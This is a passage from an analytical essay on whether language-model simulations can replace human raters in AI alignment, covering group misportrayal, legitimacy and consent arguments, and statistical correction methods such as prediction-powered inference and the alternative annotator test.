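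Models can also flatten some groups more than others. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared self-descriptions by 126 Americans with 1,512 personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. On the study's index of variety in meaning, human answers scored between 1.86 and 1.97 for each of five racial groups. When the prompt gave only a race, the models scored 1.68 for White personas but about 1.1 for Asian and Native American ones. A simulated panel could therefore make minority groups look more united than they are.

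### Identity as the source of opinion

An identity prompt gives a model one fact about a person, and that fact then shapes everything the model writes. Wang and colleagues call this essentialism, which means treating a social category as fixed and innate. GPT-4 began some replies with "Hey girl!" when speaking as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when speaking as a White man. The personas that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected were full of words such as "heritage" and "resilience", while real people of every race wrote mostly about work, family and daily life.

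Fuller profiles may fix only part of the problem. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, suggests replacing "Black woman" with something like a young Black woman in a technology job dominated by men, but concedes that whoever writes the prompt still decides which parts of her life matter. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues added age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, race remained the dominant theme, and the gap in variety between models and people closed by only about a third. Nationality can also dominate. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports the pattern its title describes, using European Social Survey data.

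Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, object to simulating people from fixed profiles, however detailed. Their example is a resident who ignores a flood warning from the city but leaves at once when a neighbour knocks. With "distrusts authorities" in the profile, the simulated resident would ignore every official warning, and without it would follow them all. In their view, a situation brings out one of a person's several identities, such as employee or parent, and the person follows the norms that go with it. They prove, under two assumptions, that a simulation with fixed personas cannot reproduce how a particular person's response to a situation differs from the group's. But their own alternative, which selects an identity for each situation, also reproduced almost none of this individual variation in their tests.

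Even the group label in a prompt can be unstable. Oldenhof and colleagues asked participants at the start and end of the experiment whether they spoke Straattaal, and 21 changed their answer. Some may have misunderstood who was eligible, and others may have revised their idea of Straattaal after seeing examples.

The charge of essentialism applies less to Amin and colleagues' method. Asking what percentage of women would call a comment toxic assumes only that women's answers have an average, and leaves open why they differ from men's. Identity prompts also have little advantage when a developer only wants a wide range of reactions, for instance to anticipate how a product could cause harm. Wang and colleagues got at least as wide a range from prompts that left out race, gender, age and disability. Randomly chosen biographies gave the widest range on most models, and star signs did well on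 one.

### Views that are missing from the text

Better prompts and training methods can't recover an opinion that the text doesn't contain or imply. Researchers have measured errors for some of these gaps, but there is little evidence beyond argument for the others.

The first gap concerns people who write little online. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 report that 37% of the world's population had never used the internet. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found larger errors in countries where fewer people are online and incomes are lower. Internet use accounted for 8% to 24% of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model. This evidence is only suggestive, because poor countries differ from rich ones in many other ways, and it does not show how well models predict the views of offline people within a rich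 country. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' predictions of individuals' answers with a simple demographic lookup. The best model tied with the lookup on an American survey. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, every model did worse than the lookup by 14 to 22 percentage points when asked for a single answer.

Languages with little text present a related problem. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4o's errors in reflecting a society's values were about five times as high for low-resource languages. Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026), in *NepPlural*, report more mixed results for Nepali. They collected 2,148 YouTube comments about young people leaving Nepal, in Nepali, English or a mixture. Three native speakers labelled 300 of them for the writer's stance on migration, motive, values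 and emotion, and so did GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

When the models had to label every comment, they agreed with one another more than the native speakers did. Their Fleiss' kappa (a score like Cohen's, but for several raters) was 0.72, against 0.55 for the speakers. But the models assigned a stance to all 116 comments that the native speakers had judged to express none. A developer who checked quality by agreement between models would have accepted these labels. Once the models could answer that a comment took no stance, they did at least as well as an individual native speaker on comments where the other two speakers agreed, so a shortage of Nepali text had not stopped them from reading the comments well. But on comments that did express a stance, they still agreed with one another more than people did (0.59 against 0.42), and so would understate how differently Nepalis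 read the same comment.

Models had more trouble writing as Nepalis than interpreting what Nepalis wrote. Nyachhyon and colleagues asked three other recent models to write as people with four specified traits. The models conveyed each trait in 59% to 77% of the texts but all four in only 33%. If success on each trait were independent, we would expect about 24%, so the 33% is less damning than it sounds. The models did no better with individualist personas of a kind common in Western text than with collectivist Nepali ones, but a sample of 108 texts could have missed a gap of up to about 20 points. None of these results cover Nepalis who don't comment on YouTube.

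Critics rely mostly on argument when they claim that models miss knowledge people hold in practice or pass on by speech. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) argues that AI systems neglect work that is non-textual, poorly indexed or not in English. Lin draws an analogy with people blind from birth, who can infer much about how animals look but whose ideas differ from those of sighted people, especially about colour. The analogy also shows that much knowledge does pass through language. A more direct test would compare a model's estimates with ratings from people who have practical knowledge, such as blind people judging advice on using a screen reader.

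There is indirect evidence about views that people keep private. The Dutch participants' stated opinions had a correlation of only 0.19 with their results on a reaction-time test that measures quick associations between words and groups. In the models, stated ratings and results on an indirect word-association test correlated at 0.58 or more. This fits the idea that models learn mainly what people are willing to say. But the human correlation was calculated across individuals and the model correlation across models and prompts, and the two indirect tests were different. Human raters may also hide their views, although people probably reveal more in an anonymous rating task than in a public post.

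Opinions can also form after the training data ends. Lin calls that data a snapshot of the past and notes that attitudes to new technologies, social movements and world events can change quickly. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has found errors of this kind in simulated answers about recent events. Developers can retrain a model or give it recent news, but either way it gets only what somebody has already recorded. This is a particular problem in alignment work, where developers often want ratings of new chatbot behaviour. Until people have seen that behaviour, a model can only extrapolate from their reactions to older systems.

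### Better models, more data and incomplete human panels

Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and defenders can reasonably reply that current ones are more accurate. In the Dutch study, people scored 0.84 on the word-association test, where 1 means every answer fits the expected stereotype. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while a much smaller Qwen model scored 0.05. GPT-5.1's average ratings of the two varieties also correlated with people's at 0.94. These gains are in reproducing Dutch speakers' overall views, and they did not prevent the false gap between insiders and outsiders.

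Greater ability doesn't necessarily make a model more like people. Lin points out that developers aim to surpass human performance, so nobody should assume a model behaves like an average person. GPT-4 was better than people at detecting irony but worse at recognising a faux pas. In tests by Lutz and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model represented groups better than the Llama model ten times its size.

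More data could reduce some of these problems. Misportrayal should weaken if the training text records who wrote it, and Wang and colleagues exempt models trained on such data from their claims. *Towards Model as a Library* (2026) proposes community-sourced data for African languages. But collecting such data means asking the people simulation was meant to replace, so simulation saves money only if developers can reuse the answers many times. Adjusting the mix of personas is cheaper but achieves less. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a method that brought a set of personas about 32% closer to the worldwide distribution of personality traits than the best earlier set, but reports that misportrayal and flattening remained.

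Human panels have gaps too. PRISM, the dataset from which PERSONA took its questions, includes nobody from Nepal. Wang and colleagues chose which identities to study partly by who was available on the recruitment platform Prolific, so their human baseline also leaves out people who have never been online. A fair comparison therefore sets a simulated panel against one a developer could actually recruit. But a human panel's records show when it has no Nepali members, whereas a simulated panel returns a plausible figure for Nepalis whether or not the model has any information about them.

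Lin's published version, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, separates technical limits, which engineering can address, from conceptual ones, which come from differences between statistical and biological intelligence. Its six fallacies are equating text prediction with human intelligence, treating a model as the average human, taking similar answers as an explanation of human thinking, attributing human qualities to AI, essentialising identities, and substituting model data for human evidence. The last applies even to a technically excellent model, because the answers it gives for a group still need to be checked against answers from the group itself.

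## The case that people must be consulted even if the simulation is accurate

Misportrayal and flattening are errors that better models may eventually correct. Agnew and colleagues accept that engineers may one day stop models from inventing facts or repeating outdated attitudes, but they raise another objection that would apply even to a model that made no errors. Asking people for their judgments gives them some influence over a system, and they lose that influence when a developer predicts their answers instead.

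### Premises and conclusion

The argument has four premises:

1. Ratings tell developers what people think, and they also give the raters some say in how a system behaves.
2. People have a say only if they can authorise others to use their opinions, refuse, object, change their minds and get an answer.
3. A simulated rater can do none of this for the group it names.
4. People are entitled to some say in systems that affect them.

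It follows that a developer who replaces people with a simulation wrongs them by taking over their part in the decision, even if every predicted rating is correct.

Agnew and colleagues describe the loss in terms of representation, which requires developers to understand people's interests and respond to them, and inclusion, which requires that people hold some power over the work. Human raters can withhold data, drop out, complain, or report unethical conduct to a regulator or a newspaper. Simulating raters gives that power to the developer, who also picks the model and writes the prompt. Agnew and colleagues find it ironic that some proposals would simulate marginalised groups to remedy their exclusion, since this treats those groups' own work and experience as dispensable.

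Whether people are entitled to a say is a moral question that no experiment can settle. Agnew and colleagues argue that they are, partly by pointing to AI organisations that have publicly called for democratic input. Those organisations would be inconsistent if they then simulated the public, but this argument doesn't apply to a company that never promised participation. A better reason is that a content filter or a chatbot can affect what people are able to say or learn, whether or not they chose to use it. By this reasoning, the entitlement is strong for systems that people can't avoid and weak for something like the tone of a recipe assistant.

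### Participation as shared power

The idea that participation means power comes from city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on American federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including one she had advised. She defined participation as a redistribution of power toward people excluded from politics and the economy, and ranked eight kinds by how much power they give citizens.

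On the lowest two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or "cure" them. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may hear and be heard, but officials still decide. People can bargain or decide for themselves only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

Arnstein put attitude surveys on the consultation rung and saw little value in them when officials used nothing else. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their children. Most of the women had answered without knowing their other options, and Arnstein suggests that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

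In Denver, planners thought residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents explained that the same shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and they and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. A model that predicted survey answers perfectly would have predicted the demand for playgrounds, but it would have helped in Denver only if somebody had thought to ask about credit.

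### Acting for people and speaking for them

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), described representing people as making them present again where they are absent. Pitkin distinguished four views of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in its entry *Political Representation*. A representative may resemble the people represented, serve as a symbol they accept, or act in their interests. The fourth view concerns how representatives get their position and how people can hold them to account.

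An accurate simulated rater does very well on resemblance. It might also serve people's interests, depending on what the developer does with its answers. But it fails on procedure, because nobody in the group appointed it or can remove it.

Pitkin also denied that acting for someone means imitating them. In her example, Jones is bad with figures and sends someone else to a financial conference. A representative who imitated Jones exactly would give up in horror at the figures and probably decide badly. Similarly, a model might correctly predict how a tired rater would mark a long medical answer, but the rater might not want a developer to act on that prediction.

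In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of Alcoff's examples is close to the case of a simulated rater. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a Montreal book fair in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because the books were disempowering for Native authors, and Cameron agreed. Their complaint would have held even if the books had portrayed Native women's lives accurately. A simulated panel could likewise displace a real one, since a developer who already has figures for a group has less reason to pay its members to give ratings.

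Alcoff also discusses President Bush's response when Manuel Noriega overturned Panama's elections in 1989. Bush declared that the voice of the Panamanian people had spoken, and went on to plan an invasion. The election was good evidence that Panamanians wanted Noriega out, but they had not voted for an invasion. A developer can likewise infer too much from an accurate rating. If 60% of a group would find a joke offensive, it doesn't follow that they want a chatbot to refuse to discuss it.

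### A simulator that is never wrong

Suppose a developer has a simulator that correctly predicts how every deaf adult in a country would rate any chatbot reply. The developer runs it on 5,000 replies about cochlear implants, which some deaf people welcome and others regard as a threat to sign language. The simulator predicts that 58% would call a certain reply acceptable, and the developer trains the chatbot to give it, all without any deaf person knowing.

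A defender could say that a simulator this good could also predict who would refuse or object. The table grants it that ability.

| What a person can do | What the simulator could predict | What would still be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorise the use of an opinion | 80% would agree to take part | Anyone's permission |
| Refuse | 20% would decline | A refusal that the developer must respect |
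| Object | Many would rather be asked about sign-language teaching | Someone who can press the point |
| Change their mind | Support would fall after a public debate | The debate, and what people learn from it |
| Get an answer | Which explanation people would accept | Anyone who receives the explanation |

Even if you know for certain that a neighbour would lend you her car, you don't have her permission until she gives it. A prediction is sometimes good enough, as when doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, because those patients can't answer. That reason doesn't apply to the deaf adults, who can be asked.

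The developer can also ignore the predictions. If the simulation predicts that 42% would reject the reply, the developer can reword the question until fewer do, or abandon the exercise, without anyone outside the company finding out. Real raters know what questions they answered, so they can tell each other and complain.

If the developer always acts on the predictions as deaf people would wish, the chatbot will be the same as if they had taken part. Someone who cares only about results will see no loss, but many people would still object, just as they would object to replacing an election with a perfectly accurate poll. The objection matters far more in practice when nothing obliges the developer to act as the group would wish. An outside body that could make the developer follow the predictions would remove much of the danger, though deaf people still wouldn't have given their consent.

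Even a perfect simulator differs from a representative whom people choose for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Jane Mansbridge in which people choose a representative who already shares their aims, so they have less need to threaten punishment. The representative still explains decisions to them. This model seems to favour a perfect simulator, because such a simulator would reflect the group's aims, but the developer chooses the simulator, and the group may never hear of it.

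In *Speaking for Others* (2024), Salkin studies people who speak for groups without having been elected, such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Greta Thunberg. Someone becomes such a spokesperson when an audience treats them as one, for instance by relying on them to learn what the group's members prefer. Salkin writes about people and organisations, but developers rely on simulated raters in much the same way.

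Salkin's conditions for doing this are more lenient than the second premise in one respect. An audience must reasonably believe that the spokesperson knows enough, is willing, and has the group's authorisation or would have it. If it is sometimes enough that the group would give authorisation, a good prediction might meet that condition. But Salkin also holds that spokespeople for marginalised groups have a duty to consult them, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate dissent. She lists complaints that a group may fairly make, including misdescription, failure to consult and displacement, and the perfect simulator avoids only misdescription.

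### Paid raters have little power either

The weakest premise of this argument is that ratings give people a say. Rating is at best what Arnstein calls consultation, because a paid rater answers questions that the developer wrote and usually never learns how the answers were used. If the rater is in a minority, using the majority label may discard their answers altogether.

Raters have some influence over how a model behaves. Anthropic's early crowdworkers made its models more evasive by rewarding evasive replies, but they had no right to keep that influence when the company started using a model to judge harmlessness instead.

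Human raters also have no authority to speak for their groups. Latine Americans held no election or meeting to choose the 22 Latine raters in DICES, and each rater could speak only for themselves. Because Latine Americans as a group never had a say, replacing these raters with a model would take away only the say of those 22 people.

This objection shows that a human panel doesn't make a system legitimate simply by being human, and that replacing anonymous crowdworkers on routine comparisons takes very little power from the public. It can't show that developers should settle for giving people so little power. A developer could let a human panel propose questions, publish a dissent or veto a rule, but a simulated panel has nobody in it who could use those rights.

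### Nobody can be consulted on every label

One person spending a minute on each harmlessness comparison in Constitutional AI would need about 3,000 hours to judge them all. A panel of 100 people who each judged every comparison would need about 300,000 hours in total. Requiring this much human judgment would rule out most alignment training.

The legitimacy argument doesn't require consulting people about every label, because people can authorise a general arrangement without approving each decision made under it. A panel could set the labelling rules and let a model apply them. Developers could choose the panel by lottery, which some political theorists treat as a way of authorising representatives. To keep control over what it had authorised, the panel would need to see a sample of the labels and be able to order corrections.

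Consulting people on rules alone has a drawback, because people often don't know what they think of a rule until they see it applied to a particular case. A panel might agree that a chatbot should "avoid stereotypes" and then split over whether it may explain an ethnic joke. The panel would need to discuss difficult examples as well as rules, and to meet again when new examples arose.

### Sparing people harmful material

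Reading abuse or descriptions of violence can distress raters, and Agnew and colleagues concede that their technical objections don't address this reason for simulating them. Salkin also accepts that outsiders may sometimes speak for a group when speaking for themselves would burden its members too much. According to Stanford University, she suggests that outsiders can share the work of speaking so that it doesn't all fall on marginalised people.

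Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* replies that a group's vulnerability makes simulation more dangerous. If a model misrepresents people with suicidal thoughts, its answers could misguide treatment or policy. This is a good reason for caution with current models, but it doesn't apply to a perfect simulator because it depends on the model being wrong.

Even there, one can still reply that people should help decide which risks they take. Agnew and colleagues want participants to weigh their own rights against the dangers, and suggest asking communities whether they wish to give up their role. A developer could ask members of a group whether they would prefer to judge slurs against them, with good pay and the right to stop, or leave the job to a model. If they chose the model, the developer would be carrying out their decision by using it, and most of the objection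 would no longer apply.

Protecting people without asking them easily becomes condescension. Salkin describes a strong presumption against outsiders speaking for groups whose oppressors claimed they could not govern themselves, unless the outsiders defer to the group. Outsiders can overcome this presumption only if they have the group's authorisation and are actively in conversation with its members. A developer who simulates such a group for its own good, but never speaks to it, meets neither condition.

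### Consenting to a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's profile. It offers the best answer to the legitimacy argument because a particular person can agree to it. For example, a rater could let a developer build a twin only for judging medical advice. She could read its answers, overrule them, and have it deleted. The developer would have to explain why it rejected any of her corrections.

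Such a twin would satisfy almost all of the second premise. Agnew and colleagues suggest that participants could set a project's agenda and then monitor whether their substitutes convey their views. So their objection is to replacing people who have no control over the replacement, rather than to all simulation.

A person's right to correct her twin does little good if she can't find its mistakes. Suppose the twin rates 10,000 replies and gets 1% of them wrong. If she checks 50 at random, she has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 100 mistakes. If the twin got 5% wrong, the chance would be 92%. Random checks will probably reveal a twin that makes many mistakes, but they often miss rarer ones, which may be on the subjects she cares about most. Showing her the replies the twin was least certain about might help, provided that it tends to be less certain when it is wrong.

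Consent to a twin also covers only its owner. A thousand women may each authorise a twin, but this does not entitle the developer to say what women think. The risk of treating a twin as the voice of its group is greatest when a panel includes few members of that group. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* reports that Salkin's examples of unelected representation include a lone Black person in a room whom others treat as speaking for all Black people. Townsend and Lupin discuss people who remain a group's supposed voice even though neither they nor the group accept the role. The owner of a twin could be in this position without knowing it, because a developer might quote the twin in a project she has never heard of.

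Twins also require a great deal of personal data. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, the researcher Claudio Novelli discusses political parties' use of simulated focus groups. He and Karpas treat twins as the most accurate kind of simulation but the most difficult legally and computationally. Novelli generally prefers synthetic populations that match overall statistics without copying anybody. This protects privacy but leaves nobody who can correct the simulation or withdraw from it.

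### What public consultations have changed

Two AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. For this project, called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic turned the results into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with its own, and trained a test model on it. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and was about equally capable.

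The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's public product. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution, or list of principles, for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic has since replaced that constitution.

OpenAI asked people to react to rules that it had already written. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, whose views the company compared with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement, participants originally from more than 50 countries, and changes that included the guidelines on political content. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies of around 1,000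 people that OpenAI ran in preparation.

A new rule in the Model Spec does not immediately change how a model behaves. OpenAI reported in the same article that its models had become significantly better at following the document but still had considerable room to improve. Participants who wanted different political answers would therefore have to wait until models were trained to follow the new text.

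The two exercises involved similar numbers of people, but Anthropic's gave them more control over the agenda. High agreement with a finished text is hard to interpret because people may approve of what they see without knowing the alternatives, which was also the problem with the playground surveys Arnstein describes. She also describes a meeting in New Haven where officials told several hundred residents that they were participating in planning and then, to prove it, asked for a show of hands for or against a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. OpenAI's survey was more useful because it found disagreements, and the company acted on some of them. But Anthropic and OpenAI both kept the final decision, which puts their exercises no higher than the middle of Arnstein's ladder.

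OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way to help keep humanity in control of AI. An occasional survey can't give people much control. If a company is free to ignore the results, the people it surveys have only slightly more power than people whose answers it predicted. They gain more power when the company commits in advance to, for example, publishing every proposal, explaining each rejection, and consulting the same people before it changes the rules again.

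### Where a prediction is enough

Even the strongest supporters of simulation leave some decisions to people, such as the high-stakes and moral ones that Amin and colleagues mention. Andrew Hundt, one of the sceptics Scientific American interviewed, still thinks simulated answers could help with preliminary tests if researchers set them aside once the real study begins.

Novelli's advice to political parties suggests when simulated groups are acceptable. He would not use them to learn how people make sense of politics. When a party is choosing what to do, he would allow them in internal brainstorming but not in deciding whether to enter an alliance, because the consequences are too serious. Karpas adds that it matters whether the party can reverse the decision.

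In alignment work, reversibility and risk are useful but insufficient tests of whether people must be consulted. A developer could reverse a rule about how a chatbot describes a religion, but the religion's members might still reasonably expect to help write it. Consultation seems necessary for decisions about what counts as harm to a group, whose view prevails when groups conflict, and whether to simulate a group at all. Developers can't use ratings to make these decisions, because the decisions determine what the ratings mean.

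Predicting people's answers is enough for many smaller jobs. A developer can use simulated raters to find unclear survey questions, or to pick out replies that real raters should see because groups are likely to disagree about them. A model can also apply a rule that people have already agreed on, if they can inspect its work. Few people would want to vote on minor choices, such as whether a summary should have four sentences or five.

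Many tasks involve both kinds of decision. For example, gay people should help decide whether a chatbot may use a slur that some of them have reclaimed when a user says it first, because they disagree about it and have to live with the answer. Once they have helped settle the rule, a model can check a million replies against it.

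## The case for simulated labels corrected by human ones

A developer can combine simulated and human ratings. A model rates every item, and people rate a small sample of the same items to produce what are called anchor labels. The developer then uses the difference between the two sets of ratings on that sample to correct the model's figures. Supporters of this approach can accept much of what critics say about misportrayal and flattening, because the correction doesn't assume that the model is accurate.

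### Resembling people and correcting for error

Many researchers justify simulated answers by showing that they resemble real ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this heuristic validation. A researcher compares a model with people on some questions, finds a close match, and trusts the model on related questions that nobody has answered. Hullman and colleagues argue that even a very close match can't rule out systematic error on the new questions. For firm conclusions, they prefer statistical calibration, which uses human answers to the question being studied to correct the estimate.

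A comparison covering 156 experiments in psychology and management shows that agreement between models and people can mislead. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. On socially sensitive subjects such as race and gender, the share of effects they reproduced fell from 77% to 42%. Some of the matches may also come from memory, since a model's training data may have included descriptions of the experiment. Of 53 studies that compared models with people, only one used new scenarios.

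Small errors matter most when they differ between groups. Suppose that younger and older raters each call 50% of a set of replies offensive, but a model predicts 55% for the younger raters and 45% for the older ones. The model is only five points off for each group, and its errors average zero, but it shows a ten-point generational divide that doesn't exist. In a December 2025 blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman warns that this is quite plausible, because a model may be more accurate for some kinds of people than for others. In one simulation described by Hullman and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

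### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a widely used method of calibration. To estimate an average, a researcher takes the model's average over all items and adds the average gap between human and simulated labels on the anchors:

corrected average = average simulated label on all items + average of (human label − simulated label) on the anchors

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 10,000 chatbot replies a group would find unsafe. A simulated rater labels 62% of them unsafe. The developer picks 200 replies at random and has members of the group judge them. The human and simulated labels agree on 166. The simulated rater labels 26 replies unsafe that the humans label safe, and 8 safe that the humans label unsafe. In this sample, the simulated rater overstates the unsafe share by (26 − 8)/200, or 9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 62% −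 9% = 53%.

The gaps on individual replies have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the estimate's standard error is 0.4/√200, or about 0.03. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.59 and excludes the model's original figure. More simulated labels would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the anchors.

| Anchors | Standard error, corrected estimate | Standard error, human labels alone |
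| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

A group that makes up 2.5% of a general panel would supply only five of the 200 anchors. Its interval would extend about 35 points in each direction, which is too wide to be useful.

Each group needs its own anchors, because applying the whole panel's average gap to a small group can make its estimate worse. Suppose the simulated figure is 62% for everyone, which is 12 points too high for the majority and 18 points too low for a minority that makes up a tenth of the panel. The average gap is −9 points (0.9 × −12 + 0.1 × 18). Applying it to the minority lowers the estimate from 62% to 53% when the truth is 80%, so the error grows from 18 points to 27. A standard error of 3 points takes about 180 anchors per group, or about 3,600 for twenty groups.

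The method also requires the anchors to be a random sample of the items and people that the estimate concerns, unless the researcher knows how likely each was to be chosen. The developer must not have trained the model on the anchors. Similarly, a developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that best fits the anchors will underestimate the gap between simulated and human labels on other items. The developer should therefore use one set of anchors to choose the prompt and another to make the correction.

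Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, but it doesn't identify which of the 10,000 labels are wrong. That is enough for a developer who wants to know how a group would judge a finished system, but less useful for training a reward model, which learns from individual labels. Researchers can instead predict the error for each kind of item and adjust the labels one by one, but they need enough anchors to estimate those errors.

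### How much human work the correction saves

A poor model can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A refined version of the method guards against this with a weight, λ:

corrected average = average human label on the anchors − λ × (average simulated label on the anchors − average simulated label on all items)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula. Researchers choose the value that gives the smallest standard error, so with enough anchors, a useless model does not make the estimate less precise. In the invented example, the best λ is about 0.7, and the 200 anchors combined with the simulated labels give an estimate as precise as about 350 human labels would alone.

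The saving depends on the correlation ρ between human and simulated labels. With plenty of simulated labels, the method multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). The correlation in the example is 0.67, which gives a factor of about 1.8, while a correlation of 0.35 would give only 1.14.

Published gains from simulated participants are near the lower figure. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which made the results no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have. Another study used 100 human answers to correct simulated ones in two large social surveys and found gains of up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains for labelling text, where people usually agree more. But a group's judgments of contested replies are closer to opinions than to ordinary labels, so the gains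 may be smallest where disagreement matters most.

Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the model's bias still needs the model. That depends partly on price. Banerjee and colleagues reported prices of $1.30 for a human comparison and one to two cents for a synthetic one. At those prices, 200 anchors and 10,000 simulated labels would cost $360 to $460. The same money would buy about 280 to 350 human labels, so the developer in the example would save little or nothing. With 2,000 simulated labels instead of 10,000, the estimate would be nearly as precise and clearly cheaper than one from human labels alone.

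### The alternative annotator test

Prediction-powered inference needs human labels for each new estimate. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a trial to decide whether a model can take over the labelling. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
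3. The model's score is the share of items on which it matched the others at least as well as that person did. The person's score is the share on which they did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. The researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's score because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. The model beats the person if its score is significantly higher than what remains.
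5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The result depends heavily on the allowance. In an analysis of four models, all failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05, and almost all passed when it was above 0.3. A model that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but may not be as good as a person.

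A model whose labels never reflect a minority's dissent can easily pass the test proposed by Calderon and colleagues, which leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining raters. They prove that, for choices between labels, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score. Suppose ten raters, three of them from immigrant families, judge 100 replies. All ten agree on 80, but on the other 20 the three say the reply is unsafe and the seven say it is safe. A model that always gives the majority's answer ties with each of the seven on every reply. Compared with each of the three, it matches the remaining raters better on the 20 contested replies and ties on the rest. With an allowance of 0.1 in the model's favor, a tie counts as a win, so the model beats all ten people.

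A second model that reproduces the three dissenters' judgments perfectly would fail. It ties with each of the three dissenters, but it scores 0.8 when compared with each of the other seven people, who score 1, so it does as well as only three of the ten.

Calderon and colleagues note that high disagreement usually makes a model fail, which they see as a useful warning that the guidelines are unclear or the task is subjective. Inconsistent raters do trigger this warning, but a minority that dissents consistently doesn't. Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and suggest giving extra weight to minority raters or to items that a single rater flags. The outcome then depends on the weights the researcher chooses. In the invented panel, the majority-following model would still pass if each of the three dissenters were counted three times, but would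 fail if each were counted four times.

Running the test separately within each group would be simpler. Tested against only the three dissenters, the majority-following model disagrees with all of them on all 20 contested replies and fails. Testing each group requires at least three of its members to label 50 to 100 items, which is cheap for two or three groups but not for fifty.

The test is also weak when one label is much more common than the others. In one dataset of summary ratings, the majority gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gave the top mark would pass. A model that never objects to anything could likewise pass on a safety dataset where most replies are harmless. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rarer majority labels, which would help with rare harms but not with views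 that never win a majority.

### More anchors where the model errs most

A random sample includes few human ratings from small groups with which to correct the simulated ones. Mehrotra and colleagues try to spend a fixed budget better with a method they call perspective-driven inference, which treats each group's average as a separate quantity to estimate. It starts with human ratings from a random sample. A simple statistical model trained on these ratings predicts the size of the language model's error from a rater's age, gender, race and education. The next batch includes more raters for whom the predicted error is high, and the predictions improve with each batch. To avoid distorting the averages, the method weights each rating by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a rating with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times.

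Mehrotra and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are, with a budget of 200 human ratings. The table gives the average error in percentage points over 20 trials with GPT-5.2.

| Age group | Model alone, best prompt | Corrected, random anchors | Corrected, targeted anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–34 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 35–49 | 10.1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 50 and over | 24.5 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

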